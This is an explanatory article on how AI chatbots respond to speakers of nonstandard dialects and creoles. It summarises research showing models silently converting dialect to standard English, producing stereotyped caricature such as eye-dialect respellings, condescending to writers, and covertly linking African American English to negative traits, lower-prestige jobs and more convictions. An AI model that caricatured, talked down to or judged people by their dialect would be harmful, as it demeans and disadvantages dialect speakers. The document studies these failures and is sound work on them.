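# How AI models should write in nonstandard dialects without caricature or condescension

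## Dialects, creoles and the standard language

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and often pronunciation, used in a particular region or social group. People write to AI models in dialects and in the contact languages known as creoles. They ask questions in African American English, Nigerian Pidgin or the spoken Arabic of their city, and they request a birthday message in Jamaican Patwa or a scene in Scots. The model may answer in the standard language without mentioning the change, imitate the dialect in a way that speakers find exaggerated, or talk down to the person who wrote. Judging these replies requires some knowledge of how dialects work and why so many people hear them as mistakes.

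### Standard, vernacular, creole

The standard variety of a language is the one that schools, publishers and governments treat as correct, such as Standard American English. In *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination*, Curzan, Queen and colleagues (2023) explain how a variety gets that position, using four stages from the sociolinguist Einar Haugen. In selection, one variety spreads beyond its home, usually because its speakers have money or power. In elaboration, it gains the vocabulary and written style needed for law and science. In codification, dictionaries and usage guides fix its forms, and in acceptance, schools and employers come to demand it. This process can happen without anyone planning it. American broadcasters of the early to mid-twentieth century settled on a roughly Midwestern English because it was neither Southern nor Northeastern. A shared written form is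 useful because it lets people from different regions read the same contract.

A vernacular is the everyday variety a community speaks among itself, as opposed to the standard. A creole is a full language that grew out of contact between several languages. More than 90 percent of people in Haiti speak Haitian Creole, which has its own consistent grammar and spelling. But public schools there teach in standard French, so children learn from their teachers to see their language as wrong, according to eCampusOntario's open textbook *Human Language and Language Science*. Jamaican Patwa is also a creole, and some linguists class Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, as one.

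The line between a language and a dialect depends more on politics than on grammar. Varieties of Chinese are called dialects although their speakers often cannot understand each other, while Swedish and Norwegian are called languages although their speakers generally can. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) makes this comparison. It was passed a few weeks after the school board of Oakland, California, recognised the variety that many of its Black students spoke and decided to take it into account when teaching them Standard English. Much of the public thought the decision ridiculous, but the linguists backed the board and described the students' variety as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

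### What it means for a dialect to have rules

"Rule" here means a pattern in how people speak, not something a teacher enforces. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, part of a University of Oregon website on African American English, distinguishes prescriptive grammar, which tells people how they ought to write or talk, from descriptive grammar, which linguists work out by observing how speakers use the language. No native speaker of standard English needs a teacher to reject "He the store go to". Such impossible sentences, which linguists mark with an asterisk, are the best evidence that a variety has rules, because speakers of a dialect that was just careless standard English would have no grounds for rejecting any sentence.

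African American English (AAE), the variety that many Black Americans speak, is a good example of this because linguists have studied it closely since the 1960s. Three of its features come up often in discussions of AI writing.

Habitual "be" is an uninflected "be" that marks something as happening regularly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gives the example "he be walking to school", which means that he usually walks to school and leaves open whether he is walking there now. For an action in progress, a speaker would say "he walking to school" or "he's walking to school". Standard English has no verb form for this habitual meaning and uses a word like "usually" instead.

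Habitual "be" has limits that an outsider would hardly guess. According to *African American English*, a survey chapter in the contact-language database APiCS Online, speakers negate "Sue be singing" with "don't" ("Sue don't be singing"), and they cannot form a question by moving "be" to the front. Whether "be" is possible also depends on the meaning of the whole sentence. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is good AAE because the pools are found there in church after church, but "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" is not, because a single pool stays where it was built and nothing recurs. A writer who thinks "be" is simply the dialect's word for "is" will produce ungrammatical sentences like the second one.

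AAE speakers can leave out the copula, the form of "be" that links a subject to a description, so "she fun" means "she's fun". Leaving it out adds no meaning, whereas "she be fun" means that she is regularly fun. Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, showed that AAE does have a present-tense copula, although some early observers had concluded that it had none, like Hungarian and Hebrew. He and his colleagues had recorded six groups of boys and young men in Harlem talking among themselves, along with a sample of working-class adults. The speakers kept using the verb in the past tense, in commands ("Be cool, brothers!") and at the end of a clause ("That's what he is"), and they kept the "m" in "I'm" in well over 99 percent of cases.

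Labov's explanation was that AAE has the copula and that its speakers delete it under precise conditions. AAE can drop "is" or "are" wherever standard English can shorten it to "'s" or "'re", and only there. AAE therefore allows "he wild", because standard English allows "he's wild", but not "he's as nice as he says he", because standard English does not allow "he's as nice as he says he's". Labov found apparent exceptions, such as sentences beginning "What I mean" with no "is" after it, but many white speakers accept those too, so he attributed them to a separate process. Speakers follow this rule without being taught it, and its precision is hard to reconcile with the idea that their speech is lazy.

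Negative concord is the use of two or more negative words to express a single negation. "I didn't eat nothing" means that the speaker ate nothing. Blanchette, Nadeu and colleagues (2018), in *The division of labor between syntax and pragmatics*, distinguish this from true double negation, where each negative counts separately and the same words would mean that the speaker did eat something. A recorded speaker quoted by ORAAL uses four negatives: "I ain't never had no money no way." Standard French is enough to answer the common complaint that such sentences are illogical because two negatives make a positive. It uses negative concord too, without stigma. "Je n'ai jamais rien dit à personne", an example in *Negative Concord in an English of the Southern US*, is word for word "I have never said nothing to nobody".

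Many vernaculars besides AAE have negative concord, so it doesn't identify a speaker's dialect by itself. Putting the negative verb first in a statement, as in "can't nobody tell you", is more distinctive. A reader who knows only standard English could mistake this for the start of a question.

### How much dialect is normal

All of these features are optional. Labov found that every AAE speaker he studied sometimes kept the copula where the rule allowed them to drop it. Feature density, or how often dialect features occur in a text (for example, per 10,000 sentences), is lower in ordinary speech than many outsiders would expect.

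De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 short stretches of conversation from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. They used only interviews in which the interviewer was Black and close to the speaker, since people tend to shift toward the standard with strangers. A linguist then marked five grammatical features: the three above, the missing "-s" in "when he come down here", and the "was" in "what they was doing". Of the 100 stretches, 37 contained none of the five. Habitual "be" appeared in 14 of the 500 turns. The count leaves out pronunciation, vocabulary and other grammatical features, so a stretch with none of the five may still have sounded recognisably AAE. Even so, a text that puts habitual "be" in every sentence resembles very little of what these people said.

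How often speakers use a dialect feature also depends on whom they are talking to. Rickford and McNair-Knox (1994) studied interviews with a Black teenager they called Foxy Boston. According to figures repeated in *You Know My Steez*, a later study of speech style, she dropped the copula in 197 of 283 possible places (70 percent) with a Black interviewer she knew, and in 70 of 176 (40 percent) with a white interviewer she didn't know. This was one speaker, and the interviewers differed in both race and familiarity, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Much other work has found shifts in the same direction. Linguists call this style-shifting, and most other people call it code-switching. ORAAL lists three explanations: people may watch their speech more carefully in formal settings, adjust to their listeners (accommodation), or choose features to show who they are. Probably all three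 are true some of the time.

AAE also varies with region, age, class and gender. In southwest Louisiana, it may share patterns with Louisiana Creole that other Black Americans do not use. In Hyde County, on the North Carolina coast, older Black residents share many local features with their white neighbours, while younger ones have moved toward the AAE of the cities, a change that sped up during the conflicts over school integration. Teenagers' speech in 1960s Detroit was further from the standard than adults' speech. Early research concentrated on adolescent boys in inner cities, although grandmothers in Georgia speak AAE too. APiCS Online suggests that this focus may be why the public came to think of AAE as slang and street talk.

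How believable a given density of dialect features is depends on who is speaking and to whom, so there is no single correct density for a model to aim at.

### Standard language ideology

Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is inherently correct and the others are worse. The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green described it as a bias toward an "abstracted, idealized, and homogeneous spoken language". In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) adopt her definition and apply it to chatbots. They argue that calling AAE or Hawai'i Creole "broken English" requires ignoring the consistent grammar of each.

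Lippi-Green goes further and argues that nobody actually speaks the standard. In *The standard language myth*, a chapter of her book *English with an Accent* (1997), she compares it to a unicorn, which most people could draw though no one has seen one. She points out that dictionary editors define standard English as the English of educated people without saying who counts as educated, and that they seldom list three pronunciations for a word, although educated people vary far more than that. She also uses a survey by Dennis Preston, who asked 76 white students from southern Indiana to rank the fifty states, New York City and Washington DC by how correct the English was. They put their own part of the country among the best and Mississippi last, with striking agreement about Mississippi. The survey shows that these students shared a picture of where "good" English is spoken, but it is weak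 evidence about Americans in general and no evidence of how people in Mississippi talk. The novelist Flannery O'Connor came from Georgia, and her teachers in Iowa told stories about being unable to understand her.

The argument is stronger for speech than for writing. Written standard English has fairly settled conventions, though editors disagree about some of them, and people can benefit from learning them. The Linguistic Society of America acknowledged as much in the same resolution that defended AAE. The ideology begins when people go from seeing the standard as "the form we share" to seeing it as "the form that intelligent people use". Curzan and colleagues describe how a listener hears "we don't want none of that", decides that it is illogical, and concludes that the speaker cannot think precisely.

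Highly educated writers face this too. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and had used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, reads the episode as a dispute over who gets to judge English. The dispute concerned Nigerian English, which is used in the country's schools and offices and is distinct from Nigerian Pidgin.

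### Three ways for a reply to fail

Suppose an AAE speaker asks a model to shorten a message to her cousin that includes the line "the landlord don't be fixing nothing", and the model changes the line to "The landlord never fixes anything." This is silent standardization, which means answering or rewriting in the standard variety without being asked to and without saying so. The meaning is mostly preserved, but the message no longer sounds like her. If she is in a hurry, she may send it without noticing the change.

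Now suppose she asks for the message in her own voice and gets "Yo fam, my landlord be at home right now and he wuz trippin', ya feel me." This is caricature, which is dialect writing that exaggerates or misuses features or attaches stereotyped content to them. The reply uses habitual "be" for a single moment, which the grammar does not allow. Her message contained none of this slang, and "wuz" sounds exactly like "was", so the spelling only makes her look uneducated. Even with perfect grammar, the reply would be caricature if the model had added a joke about dodging the rent.

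A reply is condescending when it treats the writer as less able or less serious because of how they write. Suppose a tenant writes in dialect to ask what she can do about repairs her landlord hasn't made, and the model answers, "Good for you for speaking up! First, try writing to him in proper English, so that he takes you seriously." The reply may be kindly meant, but it corrects her English before addressing the repairs. Smith and colleagues class encouraging people to speak more "appropriately" as a form of linguistic discrimination that appears benevolent.

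The obvious fix for one failure tends to cause another. If a developer worried about silent standardization tells the model to match the user's dialect, the model has to produce habitual "be" and negative concord at a believable rate for a person it knows almost nothing about, which is how caricature happens. The developer can avoid this by keeping the model to standard English, but then a speaker who wants her own variety cannot have it, although speakers of the standard get theirs without asking. Telling her about the standardization does not solve the problem either, since a note reading "I have corrected your grammar" discloses the change but insults her.

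Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct for a general-purpose chatbot. They add that a person who asks for AAE may not speak it, and that better grammar would not solve this problem because a flawless imitation would help that person pose as a speaker.

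## How a bad reply to a dialect speaker looks

The fullest measurements of these failures come from *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), by Fleisig, Smith and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They sent messages written by native speakers of ten varieties of English to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, measured how much dialect appeared in the replies, and asked speakers of each variety to judge them. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the figures describe earlier chatbots. The paper is still the founding study in this area, and Ugwuanyi cited its figures as evidence in 2026.

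Two of the ten varieties were Standard American and Standard British English. The other eight were AAE and the Englishes of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. Fleisig and colleagues call these eight "minoritized" because they have less prestige, but point out that over a billion people speak such varieties.

The messages were about everyday matters and came from tweets in AAE, text messages from Singapore, Reddit posts about American and British cities, and personal letters for the remaining six varieties. The dialect in them was mostly light. The Jamaican letters contain phrases like "my friend who use to live", which is very different from Patwa, so the study provides little evidence about creoles.

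### What the replies kept and what they lost

The first of the two experiments used only GPT-3.5. The researchers gave it about 50 messages in each variety and told it to reply as the recipient. For each variety, they listed ten distinctive features from linguists' descriptions. The AAE list included habitual "be", the missing copula and "ain't", and the Indian English list included borrowed words like "bhajan" (a devotional song) and "isn't it?" as an all-purpose tag. Two researchers marked whether each feature appeared in each message and reply, and they agreed almost perfectly. Retention is the number of features in the replies divided by the number in the messages. The Nigerian row includes a half because it averages the two researchers' counts.

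| Variety | Retention | Features in replies | Features in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 | 26 |
| African American | 3% | 2 | 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 | 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 | 40 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 | 51 |

The 78 percent for American English is weak evidence of adapting to American writers. The American list included the "-s" in "she eats", the use of "be" wherever the standard requires it, and single negatives. Almost any paragraph of standard English contains some of these, so a model that answered everybody in the same American English would score high for American writers. It would score high for British writers too, because eight of the nine British features that survived are just as normal in American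 English. The ninth, British vocabulary such as "flat", fell by about half.

The low figures are more informative. The AAE tweets contained 63 features, and the replies to them contained two. A friend who spoke the dialect would presumably use some of its features when writing back, though not every one in the original message. The study did not include replies from human friends or relatives for comparison. Without an instruction to imitate the writer, GPT-3.5 almost never used the dialect's features, and it never introduced a feature of a minoritized variety that the writer had not used first.

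The dialect features that survived in the replies were mostly vocabulary. In the Indian English exchanges, borrowed words appeared in 17 messages and 7 replies, while missing articles, as in "I was research fellow", fell from 20.5 in the messages to 0.5 in the replies. Missing copulas in AAE, as in "You cool", fell from 15.5 to zero. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that words survive because they are more common and more visible than grammar. They also noticed that the model was often repeating the writer's own word. When a Kenyan letter mentioned beer, music and "nyawa-choma" (grilled meat), the reply mentioned all three, spelling the last "nyama choma". The model repeated "craic" and "Hogmanay" in the same way. A local word in a reply is therefore poor evidence that the model is writing in the dialect, because it is hard to answer a message about Hogmanay without naming it, whereas no topic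 requires dropping an article.

Retention was highest for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English. All three countries are populous, and the researchers take this as a sign that the amount of training text matters. That is plausible, but they compared only eight varieties and had to use population as a stand-in for the amount of text.

The replies also shifted toward American spelling. British spellings such as "favour" appeared in 59 percent of the Indian English messages but about 9 percent of the replies. For the Scottish letters, the share fell from 67 percent to about 4 percent, and even for writers of Standard British English it fell from 45 percent to about 5 percent.

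Later models still tend to use American English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) put factual questions to ten models, leaving out any question that contained a distinctively American or British word. A program then classified each answer, about 50 words long, as closer to American or British usage. It classified 76 to 79 percent of the answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as American, and 42 to 51 percent when the prompt asked for British English. The second range is harder to interpret because the program must choose one variety even when a short answer contains little that distinguishes the two. Nayeem and Rafiei did not test messages in dialect, so their result supports only the part of the earlier finding about the American default.

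### How speakers rated the replies

A reply in standard English does not necessarily offend anyone, so the researchers also asked speakers to rate the replies. They recruited at least eleven native speakers of each variety through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read twelve messages with their replies. Six replies came from GPT-3.5 with the ordinary prompt, three from GPT-3.5 with an instruction to match the style or dialect of the user's text (the imitation prompt), and three from GPT-4 with the same imitation prompt. Speakers rated 879 examples in all.

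Participants rated the replies on nine five-point scales: stereotyping, demeaning content, condescension, comprehension, naturalness, formality, warmth, friendliness and respect. They rated condescension by how much the reply treated the recipient as less intelligent, inferior or less important, and naturalness by whether the reply sounded like something they, their family or their friends would write.

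With the ordinary prompt, speakers rated replies to the minoritized varieties worse than replies to the two standard ones on most scales. They rated them 25 percent more demeaning, 19 percent more stereotyping, 15 percent more condescending, 9 percent worse at understanding the message and 8 percent less natural. These percentages compare average ratings. For example, if the average rating for demeaning content rose from 2 to 2.5, that would be a 25 percent increase, but it would not mean that a quarter of the replies demeaned someone.

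Condescension was the most consistent problem. Speakers of all eight minoritized varieties rated their replies as more condescending than speakers of the standard varieties did, and ratings were among the worst for Jamaican and Singaporean English. Indian and Jamaican English received the most demeaning replies. Replies that seemed warm or natural could still stereotype. The replies to Irish English were the warmest but also among the most stereotyping. Nigerian English speakers found their replies slightly more natural than American and British speakers found theirs, but they also saw a lot of stereotyping.

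AAE was the only minoritized variety for which replies did not score worse on stereotyping. This surprised the researchers, because much other work had found prejudice against AAE. They wondered whether someone had deliberately improved these models for AAE, but they had no evidence of it. An inoffensive reply also doesn't guarantee fair treatment in other tasks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested rated text as less professional in tone when it was in AAE.

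Speakers also rated the replies to minoritized varieties as about 10 percent more respectful, which seems inconsistent with the condescension scores. The researchers suggest that people may hear the standard variety as respectful. If so, the respect scale partly measures standard language ideology, and a condescending reply can score higher on it for being polished.

Some speakers were pleased. One Nigerian participant was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me", and a Jamaican participant was impressed by how much the model had understood. Some American and British participants called their replies "excessively friendly" or "somewhat stilted", so part of what dialect speakers disliked may have been the way chatbots wrote to everybody.

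The gaps between varieties are less certain than they look from the percentages. Participants rated only replies to their own variety, so a gap may partly reflect how different groups use a five-point scale. Prolific was not available in many of the countries concerned, so the Nigerian raters, for example, lived outside Nigeria. The texts differed too, since the American and British messages were Reddit posts about cities, while most of the others were personal letters that the model had to answer as a friend or relative. One reply to a Jamaican letter assured the sender that "Mama is doing alright" and named eight other people who were well, none of which the model could know. A model has fewer chances to make this kind of mistake when it answers a question about a city. The ranking of individual varieties is even less certain, because each variety had only about 88 rated examples, spread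 over three set-ups.

### What happened when the models imitated the writer

Comparing prompts avoids most of these problems, because the same groups of speakers rated replies that the model wrote to the same pool of messages under different instructions. The imitation prompt was an instruction to match the sender's "dialect, formality, and tone".

Instructing GPT-3.5 to write like the sender mostly backfired. Across all ten varieties, stereotyping rose by 9 percent and comprehension fell by 6 percent. Formality fell by 14 percent, which some people will like and others will find too familiar. The other scales, including naturalness, did not change significantly, so the replies did not sound noticeably more like the sender's family or friends.

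Under the same imitation prompt, speakers rated GPT-4's replies 10 percent higher than GPT-3.5's on comprehension and 6 percent higher on both warmth and friendliness. GPT-4's comprehension scores were also higher than those of GPT-3.5 with the ordinary prompt. But stereotyping rose by another 18 percent.

Between the two models, stereotyping rose by 39 percent for the standard varieties and by 14 percent for the minoritized ones. Demeaning content rose by 25 percent for the standard varieties and barely changed for the others. The gap between the groups narrowed because American and British writers were now getting caricatures too. If a model exaggerates even the variety it has seen most of, then ignorance of AAE or Singlish cannot be the whole explanation. Something about the instruction to imitate seems to make models exaggerate, and more training text in a dialect might not fix that.

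Speakers did not rate GPT-4's replies under the ordinary prompt, so the study cannot show whether those replies were better or worse than GPT-3.5's. In their summary for general readers, Fleisig and colleagues warn that larger, newer models "might make it worse". Their evidence supports this only for stereotyping when the model is prompted to imitate the dialect.

The comments show why participants gave these ratings. One AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE at all. Another said that AAE speakers know how to code-switch but a chatbot "can't make those tweaks", so its replies seemed slightly off. A Singaporean participant said the replies did not read like something a typical Singaporean would write.

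Other work has found several kinds of caricature. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4, asked to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English, exaggerated the dialect's features and filled the text with elements of Nigerian Pidgin, which nobody does in a real abstract. *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, a 2025 study of AAE in language models, includes an interview that Mixtral-8x7B continued with lines like "ah wuz livin' in dat kinda environment". An annotator strongly agreed that it sounded like someone making fun of the way some Black Americans speak. Much of the spelling is eye dialect, respellings like "wuz" that make a speaker look uneducated.

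Stereotypes can also be flattering, and a filter for hostile language would miss these. In another continuation from the same study, a conversation about a rental house turned into a speech about tough neighbourhoods and "appreciating the struggle". *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini similarly attached stereotypes about upbringing to AAE speakers in an extremely positive tone. The paper warns that the resulting melodrama can be as far from real usage as an insult.

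Matching the sender's dialect may be the wrong aim. When native speakers of six varieties of English compared replies for *DialectLLM* (2026), they strongly preferred dialect adapted to an assistant's role over the kind of dialect a user would write. De Timmerman and colleagues would not want explicit dialect prompts even if they worked.

These newer papers suggest that the American default and the stereotyping persisted in models after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They do not update the ratings for condescension or demeaning content, and neither does *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that reprints both experiments with the original models and figures. The 2024 percentages are therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but they do not reliably show how often they occur in current chatbots.

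### Signs to look for in a reply

Someone checking a single reply has no averages to go by, but the ratings and comments suggest what to look for.

- The reply repeats one or two of the writer's local words and puts everything else into the standard, down to changing "colour" to "color". This points to silent standardization. One Singaporean participant found some replies "too formal" and "a little robotic".
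- The reply contains much more dialect than the message did, which points to caricature. Another Singaporean participant described the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply as "slightly cringeworthy".
- The reply respells words without changing how they sound. This is the kind of spelling that ran through the Mixtral text the annotator heard as mockery.
- The reply gives the writer a background, a hardship or a personality that the message never mentioned. Stereotyping rose in both imitation comparisons, and a Nigerian participant felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit".
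- The reply comments on the writer's English, praises them for something ordinary or explains what they plainly know already. The ratings do not reveal which phrases people found condescending, but these all fit the survey's description of treating someone as less intelligent or less important.
- The reply is pleasant but answers a different question, or is so vague that it would suit any message. This is a failure of comprehension, the scale with the 9 percent gap. It happens outside experiments too: DW, the German broadcaster, reported that an AI assistant used by Derby City Council in England struggled in July 2025 to understand a radio presenter's Derbyshire dialect.

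## Understanding the request without judging the speaker

Before a model starts writing its reply to a dialect speaker, it may misread the message, or it may read it correctly and still treat the writer as less educated than someone who asked the same thing in the standard variety. Researchers have measured these problems separately, and progress on one has not brought progress on the other.

### Recognising dialect and using it

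De Timmerman and colleagues counted AAE features in 100 stretches of conversation from CORAAL, a public collection of more than 220 interviews with AAE speakers, in order to test models against their count. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and two set-ups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one with reasoning switched off and one with it on, so that the model works through a problem in text before answering.

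In the first task, detection, the model had to decide whether each of the five features occurred in each stretch and quote the words that contained it. It did this five times, and the majority answer counted. The researchers compared these answers with the linguist's markings. Precision (P) is the share of a model's detections that were right, and recall (R) is the share of the real cases that it found. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), so a model can't score well by flagging everything.

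The second task was to continue the conversation. The model was given the five turns, the name of the next speaker and a one-line summary of what that person conveyed next. The instructions were to write the turn that the speaker would "most naturally say", and they did not mention dialect. Each set-up produced 50 versions of each turn, for a total of 15,000. A small, older program trained to find AAE features checked these turns and the 100 actually spoken in the interviews.

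| Set-up | Detection F1, researchers' prompt | Detection F1, model's own prompt | Next turns with at least one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 0.84 | 0.91 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 0.65 | 7.5% |
| Human speakers | | | 14% |

Gemini was the best at detecting dialect features but used the least dialect itself. It scored 0.91 only after writing its own instructions, which the researchers had told it to aim at avoiding false alarms. Nearly all the detection errors were false alarms. With the researchers' prompt, every set-up found at least 92 percent of the real cases, but when the set-ups without reasoning reported a missing "-s" on a verb, they were wrong more than three quarters of the time. They usually mislabelled something real, for example by taking "we was" for a missing copula, and seldom invented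 evidence.

Recognition did not lead to use partly because the tasks made different demands. In the detection task, the prompt named a feature, defined it and gave an example, and the model had only to say whether it was there. The continuation task did not mention dialect, so the model wrote what its training made most likely, which was mostly standard English. De Timmerman and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of AAE in training text and to reward models that score AAE lower. They also suggest that training a model to reason may push it further toward standard English, because the practice problems come from mathematics, logic and programming. This would fit the low figure for Gemini with reasoning, but they did not test it.

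The shortfall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The human figure of 14 percent comes from only 100 turns, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent. The models' use of dialect was also very uneven, so an average of 5 or 7 percent doesn't mean that a model used a little AAE in every conversation. Gemini with reasoning produced no AAE feature in 63 of the 100 conversations, while in a few conversations a model used one in 46 or more of its 50 attempts.

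One linguist did all the marking, and no AAE speakers were available to check it. The grammar categories are well defined, so this matters more for the 200 comparisons in which the linguist chose the more natural of two continuations. An AAE speaker might have chosen differently. GPT-4.1 mini won over 70 percent of its comparisons with each Gemini set-up, but it also wrote the longest turns, and the longer turn won 72 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. The models were also the smaller versions of their companies' products.

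The test gave the models the role of one speaker in a conversation between two people who know each other. A chatbot answering a stranger has less reason to use AAE, so the low figures don't show that it should use more. The detection scores matter more for understanding a request. They are encouraging, but an ordinary message doesn't come with a definition of the feature the model needs to notice.

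### Questions rewritten by AAE speakers

Working out what somebody wants is a broader skill than spotting habitual "be". Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested this broader skill in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, using questions with known answers. They took 1,216 questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning from seven existing tests and hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite them so that they sounded natural but kept every number and condition. Those who rewrote the programming questions had a background in computer science. Other AAE speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing.

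On average, the models correctly answered 59.7 percent of the questions in standard English and 52.9 percent in AAE. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2 to 71.6 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86.5 to 81.0. Among the strongest models, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, dropped the least, from 89.2 to 86.6 percent. The drop was statistically significant for every model except a small version of Llama 3.

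About four fifths of GPT-4o's overall drop came from the 240 planning questions, which require working out how long a set of tasks will take. Its score on these fell from 78.3 to 31.2 percent. But when the prompt told it to think step by step, it got 66.2 percent of the same AAE questions right, so it could understand most of them. The dialect seems to have changed how it approached the task, perhaps by making it answer too quickly.

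Lin and colleagues tested two other explanations. They added typing errors to the standard questions until these were as hard for a model to predict, word by word, as the AAE versions. The larger models they tested still did worse on the AAE versions than on the questions with typos. They also used a program to insert well-known AAE grammar into the standard questions. Scores fell as the program inserted more features, but never as far as they did on the questions people had rewritten.

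Part of the difference came from ordinary phrases that don't appear on lists of AAE features. For example, the instruction to "encode" an answer might become "wrap it up" in the AAE version. Another question began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name. GPT-4o took this for a general remark and missed the instruction to use the name. A developer who tests a model only on habitual "be" and missing copulas would not find errors like these.

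Some of the rewritten questions may be less exact than the originals. "Wrap it up" is vaguer than "encode", and a human programmer might hesitate over it too. The checks for missing information make this less likely, but each question had only one rewriter and one AAE-speaking checker. The tests also ran in late 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models.

Lin and colleagues had models translate each question into standard English before answering it, which generally raised scores on both the AAE and standard versions. Scores on the AAE questions were still lower than scores on the standard questions without this step, and the longer answers cost more to produce. Translation can also lose information that the answer depends on. For example, "he be late" means that he is often late, so a model that translates it as "he is late" bases the rest of its reasoning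 on a mistake.

### What a model infers about the writer

A model can understand a message fully and still rate its writer lower because of the dialect. Asking the model directly is unlikely to reveal this, since companies train their models to avoid such statements. Sociolinguists address the same problem in people with matched guise experiments. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge what the speakers are like, without being asked what they think of either group.

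In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this for language models and called it matched guise probing. They started from 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says … tends to be", without mentioning race. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so they could see how likely "intelligent" or "lazy" was after each version.

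They scored each adjective x as follows:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x | AAE version of text i) / P(x | standard version of text i) ]

P is the probability the model assigns to the adjective after that version of the text. Suppose the probability of "lazy" is 0.002 after the AAE version of a tweet and 0.001 after the standard version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If the two probabilities were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0. The score q is the average of these logarithms over all n pairs of texts. A positive q means that the model associates the adjective more strongly with AAE than with the standard, and a negative q means the opposite.

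The researchers ran this on twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They also compared AAE tweets with unrelated tweets in standard English, since two real people seldom write the same thing, and got broadly the same results.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, lists the highest-scoring adjectives. For GPT-4, the top five for prompts in AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts named Black people instead of using AAE, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call bias in response to dialect covert and bias in response to named race overt.

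They also compared the adjectives with a series of surveys from 1933 to 2012 in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' covert associations were more negative than anything those surveys had recorded about African Americans. This is the paper's most quoted finding, but it is less reliable than the rest. Survey respondents were describing a named group, while the models were completing a sentence about whoever wrote a tweet. The score is also only a ratio, so a word can be twice as likely after AAE and still be very unlikely. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot will often call anyone rude.

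The direction of the bias is much better supported. The researchers also tested texts with random errors and texts in other dialects, including Appalachian English, and found that a general bias against errors or dialects could not account for the results. Each of the eight AAE features they tested separately triggered the stereotypes, even the spelling "-in" for "-ing", and texts with more features triggered them more strongly.

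### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues then tested decisions instead of adjectives. Across 84 occupations, the models linked jobs in general less strongly with AAE than with standard English. The jobs they linked least with AAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. The jobs they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard, along with several in music and entertainment. Occupations more strongly linked with AAE tended to have lower prestige, although the strength of the link explained only about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

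In another experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on one of the same tweets, none of which had anything to do with a crime. They convicted 68.7 percent of the time for AAE tweets and 62.1 percent for standard English ones. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models sentenced the defendant to death rather than life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of the AAE cases and 22.8 percent of the standard English ones.

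No court decides cases like this, and the researchers say they do not support using models for it. The overall rates mean very little, because a tweet about a bad dream is no reason to convict or acquit anyone. The difference between the dialects is important because it should have been zero for the paired tweets, where only the dialect changed. The published rates also include the unpaired tweets, where the subject matter may have contributed to the difference.

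### Feedback training and hidden bias

Companies train chatbots on human judgements of their answers, partly to stop them from saying racist things. Hofmann and colleagues examined how this training affects covert bias by comparing GPT-3, which had not had it, with GPT-3.5, which had. When the prompt named Black people, GPT-3's top adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were all positive. When the prompt contained AAE and did not mention race, the training made no clear difference. On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), the top adjectives averaged −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

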